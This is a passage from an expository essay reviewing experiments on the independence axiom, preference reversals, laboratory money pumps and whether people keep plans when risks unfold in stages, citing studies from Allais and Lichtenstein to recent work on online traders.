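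Allais's original pair is less vulnerable to this problem. The difference in expected utility is the same in both choices, so errors should produce the Allais and reverse patterns equally often. Researchers can therefore subtract the reverse choices from the Allais choices and treat the remainder as a rough measure of real preference. In Nairobi, errors probably reduced the measured effect, because they pull the share choosing each option towards 50%. At high stakes, this would have lowered the 56.0% and raised the 31.8%. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that the true gap was larger than they measured.

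Experimenters can avoid the problem with the common ratio effect by asking people for values instead of choices. For example, they can ask what sum for certain is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what prize would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same answer to both questions, and random errors should raise her answers about as often as they lower them. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) used paired valuations like these and found no systematic preference behind the common ratio effect. Their choice tasks showed how noise could produce the effect.

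Gneezy and colleagues doubt that this result carries over to high stakes. The largest prize in the McGranaghan experiment was $54, and because the experimenters paid out only a few decisions, participants earned an average of $1.51 from them. Gneezy and colleagues also point out that experimenters usually elicit values with a long list of choices and pay one at random. This again makes the sure sum uncertain, which may remove what attracts people to it. So the valuation results weaken the evidence for the common ratio effect at small stakes, but they do not explain away the larger gap in Nairobi.

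Some Allais choices may also come from how people compare the two options. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) tested this with 283 people in Lausanne, most of them students. They compared probability weighting with salience theory, which holds that people pay most attention to the outcomes in which the two options differ most. Everyone faced the same gambles in two forms. In one, the two options paid out independently. In the other, one draw determined both payouts, as with the hundred numbered tickets in the earlier explanation of Allais's choices. Probability weighting predicts the same behavior in both forms because the odds in each gamble don't change, whereas salience theory predicts Allais choices only when the options pay out independently.

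People showed the Allais pattern 28.3% of the time when the two lotteries' payoffs were independent and 16.9% of the time when one draw settled both. The reverse pattern was equally common in both cases, and Bruhin and colleagues treat it as noise. Subtracting it leaves Allais choices about twice as frequent with independent payoffs as with a single draw. In a statistical model that assigned people to the theory that best fit their choices, 38% fit prospect theory, 34% salience theory and 28% expected utility.

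A trader could make the Allais pattern appear or disappear in the salience group by changing how he presents the options. These people do not have Allais-type preferences in the sense used here, because salience theory allows preferences to be intransitive. They also showed about 1.5 times as many preference reversals as the others, so a trader might do better to try a circular series of swaps on them.

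### Larger inconsistencies elsewhere

Most tests of independence assume that people can at least rank their options and recognise better odds. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions together with independence. They gave each of 168 students 50 budgets to spend on three securities, each paying out in one of three equally likely events. Prices varied between budgets, and the computer picked one round at random to pay for real.

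With this many choices, they could check three increasingly strict requirements for each student:

- **Ordering:** the choices fit some consistent ranking of the bundles on offer.
- **Monotonicity:** the ranking also favours better odds. A student who buys more of a dearer security than of a cheaper one fails this test, because the events are equally likely and she could have had the same odds for less money by swapping the two amounts.
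- **Expected utility:** the ranking also satisfies independence.

They measured each failure by how far they had to shrink the student's budgets before her choices met the requirement. If the budgets have to shrink by 10%, she is in effect wasting up to a tenth of her money.

No student met the second requirement perfectly. On average, budgets had to shrink by 12.5% for a student's choices to satisfy ordering and monotonicity, but by only another 2.3 percentage points to satisfy expected utility as well. The first reduction was larger than the second for 85% of students, and 65 of the 168 needed no second reduction. Theories that allow violations of independence, such as rank-dependent utility, would therefore explain little of how most of these students departed from expected utility.

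A trader trying to exploit people would have more opportunities with the larger departures from expected utility. Someone who overlooks better odds makes dominated choices, so the trader can profit by selling her something she could buy for less elsewhere, without a sequence of trades. Many of these failures are probably careless errors, which he could not predict well enough to build a money pump around, but he can profit from them whenever they happen.

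However, the experiment may understate the role of independence because every event had a one-in-three chance. The students never had to judge small chances such as 1%, which insurers and lottery operators largely deal in, or the difference between 99% and certainty. Probability weights depart most from the stated odds in these cases.

### Do people stand by their choices?

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, made Allais's choices when he first saw the problem. He later reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people would do the same, pointing out the conflict would be enough to protect them from exploitation.

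Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people stand by choices that violate standard axioms. They showed 110 people, mostly students, rules in the form of simple diagrams and asked whether they wanted each rule to choose for them or preferred to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including independence. Another six were their opposites, such as preferring C to A after choosing A over B and B over C, included to detect people who would agree to any rule. The participants then chose between lotteries likely to make them violate the axioms. Finally, the experimenters showed them each conflict between their lottery choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid.

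In the laboratory, 83% of people wanted the independence axiom used to make choices for them, while 14% wanted its opposite. But 75% of those who picked independence later violated it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people that focused on independence. The table shows what people did about conflicts between the axiom and their own choices. The rows do not add up to 100% because a few people made other changes.

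| Rule that people chose and then violated | Conflicts | Left as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed lottery choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
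| Irrelevant alternatives, laboratory | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Better odds (monotonicity), laboratory | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |

("Irrelevant alternatives" is the rule that if you choose one lottery out of three, you should also choose it when one of the others is missing.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes. Their results support this for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, but much less for independence. When people's lottery choices conflicted with independence, they revised the choices to fit it only about a third of the time. In both versions of the experiment, they kept their choices in more than 60% of these conflicts, either by dropping the rule or by accepting the inconsistency. Online, they were just as willing to revise their choices to fit the *opposite* of independence, which suggests that some were deferring to whichever rule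 was on the screen. People who scored high on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop independence as to change their choices, whereas low scorers more often changed their choices.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. They found that people revised their choices to fit the axiom significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They found no significant difference for independence, either in the laboratory or online. Their new experiment, with 451 people, confirmed the original findings for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects, but did not test independence. Of the 86 later papers they checked that cite Nielsen and Rehbeck, 64% used the study as evidence that people regard violations as mistakes or will revise them.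 That reading is too broad if independence is an exception.

People may fail to revise because they disagree with independence or because they don't understand it. The axiom involves mixing lotteries, and the rules that people revised least in the laboratory all involved mixtures. Giving people the arguments can help tell these explanations apart. Slovic and Tversky did this in 1974 with 29 people and hypothetical prizes, and violations persisted. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the exercise to modern experimental standards. According to Bayle and colleagues, people in that study still violated independence after reading Savage's case for it.

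Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had favoured the axioms by showing them alongside their opposites, which would make any sensible rule look good. They left out the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they might regret. They also let everyone revise their choices, including people who had never endorsed the rule. They did not test the full independence axiom, but they did test *branch independence*, the part that people violate when they make the Allais choices in his original pair. Under this principle, if two lotteries share a payoff with the same probability, replacing it with another shared payoff should not change your preference. In Allais's pair, the shared payoff is the one on tickets 12 to 100.

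Only 40% of Herweg and colleagues' 237 participants wanted their choices made according to branch independence, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Across the four axioms Herweg and colleagues tested, about a quarter of the cases were clear violations that they could classify as mistakes or as intentional. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Of these violations, 70% were intentional, and intentional violations also significantly outnumbered mistakes for branch independence alone. However, they based some of the branch independence questions on an earlier experiment in which reverse choices had outnumbered Allais choices, so the violations that people stood by were not necessarily Allais choices.

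The best evidence on the other side comes from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), which breaks independence into six principles that are easier to understand. One is that a two-stage gamble is worth the same as a one-stage gamble with the same overall odds, which the trader with the card and the wheel also has to assume. The researchers asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, showed them pairs of their answers, and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. They included some pairs that were already consistent, to check whether students would change their answers just because they were asked.

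Among the 237 students who came back for a second session, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. The students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they were not changing answers at random. They may still have guessed what the experimenters wanted, and no money depended on their choices. But the result suggests that many people who violate independence would accept each of its steps if they saw them one at a time.

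The exception was a principle that Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of background counterfactuals, which roughly means that outcomes that could have happened but didn't should not affect a choice. Inconsistencies with this principle did not decline, however often students reconsidered. Machina rejects a similar principle in his defence of Allais-type preferences.

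## Laboratory attempts to run a money pump

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people their inconsistent choices and gave them a chance to revise. Other experimenters have made people lose money through their inconsistencies. Nearly all of them exploited preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

### One round of the pump

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted preference reversals before they observed them. They had noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chances of winning, while the prices people gave depended mostly on the size of the prize. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they therefore paired bets with about the same average payout, a safer bet with a likely small win and a long shot with a less likely large one. Of 173 students asked about imaginary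 bets, 73% gave the long shot the higher price every time they had chosen the safer bet.

The two researchers then tested 14 students one at a time, with real payments of up to $8. Each student answered every question three times, with reminders of earlier answers before the last. Even so, 11 of the 14 reversed at least once in the predicted direction. One pair of bets was:

- **Safer bet:** a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, otherwise a loss of 100 (386 points on average).
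- **Long shot:** an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, otherwise a loss of 150 (385 points on average).

In May 1968, according to Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*, Lichtenstein questioned a student who had chosen the safer bet all three times. His final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the long shot. She took him through three trades:

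1. He buys the long shot from her for 550 points.
2. He swaps it for the safer bet, which he prefers.
3. He sells her the safer bet for 401 points, one more than he had asked.

The student ends with neither bet, just as he started, but he has lost 149 points. Lichtenstein could start again immediately, as Gustafsson's dean could, because nobody has to play either bet.

The student agreed to every step and saw what was happening. He accepted that his answers were inconsistent, but he couldn't find one he wanted to give up. He couldn't ask more than 400 points for the safer bet, because that was the most he could win from it, and he wouldn't sell the long shot for as little as 399. He still said he would be happier playing the safer bet.

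Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed all 11 students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything. The trades were only illustrations, so the students lost no money through them.

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes an experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, which also did not run a money pump. The 44 people who completed the game, including seven who worked as dealers in the city, gambled their own money with chips worth 5 to 25 cents. When they chose the safer of two favourable bets, they put a higher price on the long shot 81% of the time. The opposite reversal occurred in only 10% of the cases where they chose the long shot. Results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75, with an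 average loss of $2.36. These were ordinary gambling results, and the entrance fees were high enough that even a player who priced every bet perfectly could expect no profit. The experiment shows that people make exploitable errors with their own money, but not that they would accept the series of trades in a money pump.

### Experiments that took the money

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, ran a money pump with real money. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes the procedure. Subjects started with $7, chose between the bets in six pairs and put a price on each of the 12 bets. The experimenters told them that they might have to make any trade consistent with their answers, but did not mention a pump. They then took each subject through one round of trades for every pair in which the subject had chosen one bet but priced the other higher. Someone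 who chose the safer bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5 lost $2. Subjects then repeated the whole exercise. A comparison group did the same tasks twice without a pump.

| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

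The price gap is the difference between the two prices in a reversal, and a subject loses that amount in each round of the pump. Multiplying the averages suggests that the pumped subjects lost roughly $8 each in the first run and $3 in the second. For comparison, the bets paid between $1 and $4 on average.

Reversals fell by a third in the pumped group and by a ninth in the other group, so being pumped seems to have made people more consistent. But the pumped group started with more reversals, and in the second run both groups reversed about equally often. They differed more clearly in the size of their errors, which by then were about half as large in the pumped group. The unpumped group's price gaps also narrowed, so practice alone explains some of the improvement.

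Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran only the money pump, and their 83 subjects never played the bets. For each of three pairs of bets, subjects stated which bet they preferred and a "fair" price for each, knowing that they would have to trade on those answers if asked. Anyone who put the higher price on the bet they liked less lost money in a round of trades and then answered again about the same pair. This was repeated until their answers were consistent.

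Braga reports that 29 people reversed on the first pair and needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Five of them reversed again on the second pair, and none did on the third. Of the 54 who were consistent on the first pair, 11 reversed on the second. On the third pair, only one of the 40 people already pumped reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had not been. So people learned quickly and applied the lesson to new bets.

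However, the subjects may not have learned anything about their own preferences. As Braga points out, they could never play the bets, so it made no difference to them which one they said they preferred. Any consistent set of answers would have saved them from losing money.

Subjects in both experiments also had to honour their stated prices and preferences and could not back out halfway through, which gave the exploiter an advantage that a real trader rarely has. Lichtenstein's student accepted each trade willingly, as a true money pump requires, but no money was at stake. In the experiments that took real money, subjects had agreed in advance to trades they might have refused at the time.

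### Subjects changed their prices

*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) found that people who have been money-pumped become more consistent in other decisions, even hypothetical ones where nobody can exploit them. Some of these decisions involved lotteries for environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent by lowering the values they stated for bets, mainly the long shots, rather than by changing which bets they chose.

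This fits the psychological evidence on what causes reversals. In a 1990 experiment that Braga reviews, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman asked people to compare each bet with a sum of money that lay between the prices they had given for the two bets. In 66% of the reversals the researchers could diagnose this way, people had overpriced the long shot, choosing the sum over a bet they had priced above it. In another 18%, people had both overpriced the long shot and underpriced the safer bet. Only 10% came from circular choices.

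Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people overprice long shots because they start from the prize and don't adjust far enough for everything else. Their student had reasoned that he had about a one in three chance of winning and that 550 was about a third of 1,600. He left out the two in three chance of losing 150 points.

In most of these cases, then, the pump worked because people were using an arithmetical shortcut. The experiments show that people will correct such a shortcut when it costs them money, but this is weak evidence that they would give up a settled attitude to risk.

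People may not need to lose money to learn from a money pump. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a later experiment in which Cherry and Shogren taught people about money pumps through hypothetical examples, with effects similar to those of real losses. Being pumped, whether for real or in an example, also tended to lower the values people later put on other lotteries with small chances of winning, so the lesson could also protect them from unfavourable prices.

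### Whether ordinary markets teach the same lesson

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get such a clear lesson. Loomes and colleagues observe that ordinary consumers encounter transparent money-pumping only in confidence tricks. People probably avoid these tricks by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, rather than by making their preferences consistent. Professional traders profit from inconsistent market prices, but this affects consumers only indirectly.

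An honest seller would also have little reason to complete the pump, as in the coin-flip example. When Lichtenstein sells the student a bet worth 385 points for 550, she makes 165 points on average. If she then swaps it for the safer bet and buys that back for 401, her profit falls to a guaranteed 149.

Without an exploiter, reversals may cost so little that nobody notices them. The economist Glenn Harrison calculated that inconsistent answers in one earlier experiment cost subjects an average of 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if that decision was the one that counted. Braga thinks the true cost could be several times higher, because Harrison had to assume that people's prices for the safer bets were correct. Even then, it would be far below the average of $3.27 that subjects lost per reversal in the first run of Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's pump.

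Some evidence suggests that repeated trading can reduce reversals without a pump. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, compared reversals in markets with those in individual decisions. In the published results that Braga reviews, groups of five people bid to sell the same bet five times in a row. The lowest bidder sold it at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it. Among 60 choices between bets, the usual reversals, in which people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, fell from 27 in the first round of bids to 10 in the last. Over the same rounds, the opposite reversals rose from two to eight.

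People may have been copying the market price rather than learning what the bets were worth to them. Their bids followed the previous price, which was always near the bottom of the range because the experimenters bought at the second-lowest bid. Bids for long shots vary more than bids for safer bets, so copying would lower the long-shot bids more and remove the usual reversals, whatever people's preferences were. When Loomes and colleagues controlled for this kind of copying, repeated trading narrowed the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up, but it did not reduce preference reversals. The improvement under a pump is therefore poor evidence that ordinary trading would have the same effect.

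### Reversals that may be noise

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Thomas Rietz argue that many reversals are random errors. Their paper *Preference Reversals* (2010) reanalysed existing experiments and found that real payments designed to reward honest answers brought people's choices and prices closer together. Their paper *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (2013) reports that the overall reversal rate fell only from 41% to 36%. But the pattern changed enough for a simple model of stable preferences and random errors to fit the results for paid bets, though not for imaginary ones.

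In this model, a fixed share of people truly prefer the safer bet. Everyone sometimes chooses the wrong bet and sometimes gives the wrong bet the higher price, and these errors are independent. When applied to the paid experiment that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published in 1979, the model's formulas imply that only 12% of people truly preferred the safer bet, that people chose the wrong bet 32% of the time, and that they gave the wrong bet the higher price only 8% of the time.

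It is hard to believe that people make so many errors in a simple choice between two bets and so few in the harder task of pricing them. That pattern of errors also conflicts with the evidence that most reversals come from overpricing. A good fit shows only that noise could have produced the paid results. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* tried a different model, in which each person's preferences vary at random but always satisfy expected utility. This model could reproduce the usual pattern of reversals only with assumptions about those preferences that are hard to justify.

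An exploiter who can hold people to their answers can profit from any reversal, including the opposite kind, even if it is random, because he can sell them whichever bet they overpriced. But if people can answer afresh at each trade, he can't plan around random errors and would need people who make the same mistake every time.

### What reversals have to do with independence

Someone with Allais-type preferences can rank all her options, so she shouldn't choose one bet while valuing another more highly. But the way experiments obtain prices might lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that she does.

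In the usual procedure, the subject names the lowest price she would accept for a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offer. If it is lower, she plays the bet. An expected-utility maximiser does best by naming the bet's true value to her, but this depends on independence. Braga gives an example in which a bet is worth £2.50 to her and the offers are whole pounds from £1 to £5. If she raises her price from £3 to £4, the only difference is that she plays the bet instead of getting £3 when the offer is £3. She would rather have the £3, so under independence she should name the lower price. If her preferences violate independence, the other possible results of the draw can affect her answer, and she may prefer to name £4.

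Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1987 that the pricing procedure will put some pair of bets in the wrong order under any theory that drops independence but keeps transitivity and a few other standard conditions. In their example, a person with rank-dependent preferences values the safer bet at $3.07 and the long shot at $3.04, so she chooses the safer bet. But her best responses to the pricing procedure are $3.43 for the safer bet and $4.33 for the long shot. She seems to have reversed her preference, although her preferences are transitive.

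An experimenter who held her to those prices could sell her the long shot for $4.33, swap it for the safer bet and buy that back for $3.43, leaving her 90 cents poorer. If she could refuse, she would turn down the first trade, because the long shot is worth only $3.04 to her. So an experimenter could take money from someone with Allais-type preferences this way without showing that a trader could do the same.

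Charles Holt identified a related problem in 1986. Experimenters usually pay for one task drawn at random, so a subject may treat the whole session as one large lottery. If her preferences violate independence, her choice in one task can depend on the other tasks.

Later experiments suggest that neither problem explains most reversals. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used prices only to rank the bets. Subjects knew they would play either the bet they had chosen or the one they had priced higher, so they had no reason to distort their prices as Karni and Safra described. The usual reversal still made up 45% of responses, compared with 4% for the opposite. Most of these subjects played for imaginary money, but a group with a chance of playing for real money gave similar results.

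In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) looked for circular preferences using only choices, not prices. They asked 200 people to choose between each pair of options in several sets of three. One set contained a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. Of the 100 people who saw it, 16 chose the £8 bet over the £18 bet, the sure £4 over the £8 bet, and the £18 bet over the sure £4. Only two showed the reverse cycle, making the opposite choice in all three pairs.

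Over the whole experiment, 98 people made circular choices only in the direction the researchers had predicted, 19 only in the opposite direction, and 11 in both. The other 72 made no circular choices. Random errors should produce both directions about equally often. So should the problem Holt identified, because the two circles lead to the same overall lottery when one choice is drawn at random. The results instead fit regret theory, in which the value of an option depends on the alternative because people compare what they get with what they would have got from the option they rejected.

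A trader could repeatedly charge the people with circular preferences for swapping one option for the next, but Loomes and colleagues did not try this, and circular preferences are different from Allais-type preferences.

None of these experimenters tried to pump violations of independence directly. To test the scheme with the card and the wheel, they would have had to sell people a two-stage lottery, let the first stage play out, and then charge them to change their choice. In the pumps that took real money, no risk played out between trades, and subjects lost money because the prices they gave contradicted their choices.

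## Whether people keep to their plans when risks come in stages

The trader with the card and the wheel needs a customer who buys the new ticket intending to keep it, then changes her mind when the heart comes up, without having expected to. Several experimenters have given people risks that come in stages like these, but with no trader collecting fees. The results suggest that many people change their minds, but differ on how many fail to foresee it.

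### Which step changes people's choices

To find out what produces the common ratio effect, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, divided the path from the first of its two choices to the second into small steps. Each step has a principle which holds that the change should make no difference. With the card and the wheel in place of their lotteries, the steps are:

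| Version of the problem | Next version | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between $3,000 and the wheel | Make the same choice after the heart has come up | Separability |
| Choose after the heart has come up | Commit to a choice before the trader turns over the card | Timing independence |
| Commit to a choice before the card | Choose between two lotteries that start with the card, one ending in $3,000 and one in the wheel | Frame independence |
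| Choose between the two-stage lotteries | Choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000 | Reduction of compound lotteries |

A person who satisfies all four principles cannot show the common ratio effect. Cubitt and colleagues gave different groups different versions of a choice problem, with real money at stake. People who committed in advance chose differently from people who decided when the time came, which violates timing independence.

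If this step accounts for the common ratio effect, people commit to the wheel beforehand but take the $3,000 afterwards, which is the change of mind the trader wants to charge for. However, a comparison between groups can't show how many people would change their minds, or whether they would anticipate doing so. A sophisticated chooser, who anticipates the change, also violates timing independence but refuses the trader's first offer.

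In Machina's defence of Allais-type preferences, the chooser instead violates separability. She still counts the risk she has survived, so she sticks with the wheel. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, tested this by offering people a choice between £8 and an 80% chance of £14. Some went straight to the choice, while others first had to survive a 75% risk of getting nothing, either by picking one of eight squares, six of which lost, or by picking six of eight squares, one of which lost. The second method was meant to make survivors feel luckier, since a lucky streak might make people more cautious and hide the effect that Machina predicts. Neither history detectably changed what people chose, so the risk that the trader's customers have already run probably won't make them stick with the wheel.

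He also needs them to treat the card and the wheel together as a 20% chance. *When Allais meets Ulysses*, which tested several of these principles on the same people, reports that violations of this kind of reduction depend heavily on how large the probabilities are. A pump might therefore work only at some odds.

Gustafsson's other pump, which charges a sophisticated customer to cancel a later offer, requires people to pay for having fewer choices. Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, found the opposite. They asked 40 students to bid for gambles, one of which gave a 70% chance of nothing and a 30% chance of a choice between £4 and an 80% chance of £12. Students bid an average of £4.51 when they could choose later, but only £2.42 when they had to commit in advance. The gap was proportionally similar or larger in the other two problems. The bids look unreliable,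 since students offered an average of £7.77 for one gamble whose better option paid only £2.40 on average, but nothing in them suggests that people would pay the trader to remove an option.

### Sorting people into types

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to classify people one at a time. They gave 50 students at the University of York 12 decision problems, one of which works much like the trader's scheme. The student starts by choosing between two options:

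- a 25% chance of £31 and a 75% chance of £1
- a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50

A student with common ratio preferences may most prefer to take the second option and then gamble on the £50. If she is resolute, she follows this plan. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would take the £30 instead of gambling, so she picks the first option. If she is naive, she plans to gamble but then takes the £30, and ends up with exactly £1 less in every outcome than the first option would have given her. If she had started with the first option, this would be a money pump with a £1 fee.

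Just counting the students who took this path would be unreliable, because in earlier experiments people who faced the same question twice gave different answers about 25% to 35% of the time. So Hey and Lotito also asked students to bid for each problem. Naive and resolute students should base their bids on the plan they like best, and sophisticated students on what they will actually choose. Hey and Lotito fitted a rank-dependent model to each student's 12 bids and 12 sets of decisions, and checked which type explained them best.

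*Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) used a different task and added the myopic type, who treats each decision as the last. In each of 27 problems, 71 students in Rome divided €40 between Left and Right. A random draw picked one side, and the students then divided the money they had put there between two further outcomes. A second draw determined what they won.

Suppose Left has a 60% chance of coming up, and one of the two outcomes that can follow it has an 80% chance. For one set of preferences with probability weighting, Hey and Panaccione calculated that a myopic student would put €20 on Left, a sophisticated one €24.69, and a naive or resolute one €28.88. If Left came up, the resolute student would put 81% of her money on the more likely outcome, as she had planned, while the other three would put 69% on it. Researchers can therefore tell a naive student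 from a myopic or sophisticated one by her first decision, and from a resolute one by her second.

The table shows the results of both experiments and a later one reported in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (Caferra, Hey and colleagues, 2023). "Clear departures" are students whose estimated probability weighting differed significantly from what expected utility implies.

| Study and group | People | Naive | Myopic | Resolute | Sophisticated | Expected utility |
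|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito, all | 50 | 50% | – | 40% | 10% | – |
| Hey and Lotito, clear departures | 28 | 54% | – | 43% | 4% | – |
| Hey and Panaccione, all | 71 | 13% | 10% | 55% | 23% | – |
| Hey and Panaccione, clear departures | 35 | 6% | 6% | 69% | 20% | – |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid | 58 | – | 5% | 36% | 2% | 57% |
| Caferra and colleagues, unpaid | 58 | – | 9% | 24% | 0% | 67% |

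(A dash means that the study did not include the type.)

Half of the students in the first study were naive, but only about one in eight in the second. The first study had no myopic category, which may explain part of the gap, although naive and myopic students together made up only 23% of the second. The amount of data probably matters too. Hey and Panaccione observed 54 allocations per student, each of which could take many values, whereas Hey and Lotito had only a few choices that could separate naive students from resolute ones. A resolute student who made a mistake at the second choice would have looked naive.

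The temptation to change plans also differed between the studies. Hey and Lotito's students could take a certain £30 at the second choice, and certainty usually attracts people with Allais-type preferences. Hey and Panaccione's students saw only chances between 20% and 80%, and could make the second stage safe only by splitting their money equally. Hey and Panaccione's study therefore measures the types better, but Hey and Lotito's is closer to the situation in which the trader would find customers.

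Neither classification is very firm. Hey and Lotito paid for one problem in twelve, and only the highest of five bidders played it for money, so the average decision had a one in 60 chance of affecting the student's pay. In Hey and Panaccione's study, no type fitted significantly better than the others for 35 of the 71 students.

The disagreement matters to the trader because, with fees of $20 and $100, he makes $45 on average from a naive or myopic customer and loses $30 on average to a resolute one. If everyone who clearly departs from expected utility has the preferences he is looking for, he would make about $12 per ticket sold with Hey and Lotito's mix of 15 naive and 12 resolute students. With Hey and Panaccione's mix of four naive or myopic students and 24 resolute ones, he would lose about $19 per ticket. He could protect himself by charging more than $50 for the first swap, but he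 would then profit even from customers who kept the ticket, so his profit would no longer depend on anyone changing her mind.

Hey and Panaccione's task could not have money-pumped anyone. A student's four possible payouts added up to €40 no matter how she divided the money, so no allocation could pay less than another in every outcome.

Caferra and colleagues used a similar task but hid the probabilities, which students had to judge from an animated box of coloured squares. Few students were myopic, whether or not they were paid, but the study had no separate naive category, so it can't show how many people would make a plan and then drop it. The method was also poor at telling the other types apart. In simulations, it correctly identified every myopic chooser but only half of the expected-utility maximisers, 38% of whom it classified as resolute.

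### Gamblers who plan to stop after a loss

In these experiments, any changes people made to their plans came after a chance event that only let them continue. But gamblers and investors usually face a series of wins and losses, and can stop at any point. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) tested a prediction about such people from the economist Nicholas Barberis's 2012 model of casino gambling.

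Suppose a gambler can bet $10 on a fair coin twice. She could plan to stop if she loses the first bet and continue if she wins. That plan gives her a 25% chance of winning $20, a 25% chance of breaking even and a 50% chance of losing $10. A single bet has the same chance of losing $10, but its other outcome is a 50% chance of winning $10. On Tversky and Kahneman's curves, a 25% chance of $20 is worth about $4.90 and a 50% chance of $10 about $3.70. Someone who is indifferent between making a single bet and declining it will therefore agree to the first of two.

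After the first bet, she does the opposite of what she planned, whether she won or lost. If she won, the long shot that attracted her is gone. She can keep $10 or take an even chance of $20 or nothing, which is worth only about $7.50 to her, so she stops. If she lost, she can accept being $10 down or take an even chance of being $20 down or breaking even. On the curves, that gamble is only as bad as losing about $8, so she keeps playing.

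Probability weighting makes the plan attractive, but the way people value gains and losses determines how they depart from it. In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, people tend to be cautious when ahead and take risks when behind. Heimer and colleagues show that rank-dependent utility, which has no reference point, does not predict different reactions to wins and losses. The pattern is therefore evidence for a particular theory that includes probability weighting, and only indirect evidence for the effect of violating independence.

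#### What traders planned and what they did

Heimer and colleagues tested the prediction on 187,521 customers of an online brokerage. Between 2013 and 2015, these customers opened about 15.6 million positions, mostly bets on currencies. The brokerage made them set a gain and a loss at which each position would close automatically, but they could later move these limits or close the position themselves.

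Most often, 46% of traders planned to get out after a smaller loss than gain, 32% planned the reverse, and 22% set equal limits, which was the default. After losses, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, while after gains they most often sold before reaching the gain limit. Taking borrowed money into account, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.5 points larger.

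The limits may not have been firm plans, since traders knew they could change them. Traders may also have been overconfident or reacted to news, although the median position lasted only 3.6 hours. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 2,621 people in total. In the main one, 295 people could bet 50 cents on a fair coin. One group could bet once, another could bet up to 26 times, and a third had to set binding gain and loss limits before deciding whether to start the same series of up to 26 bets.

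Of the people in the third group who started, 84% set a smaller limit for losses than for gains. Their average limits were $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains. People who could decide as they went along did the reverse. They were roughly 20 percentage points less likely to continue after winning the first bet than after losing it.

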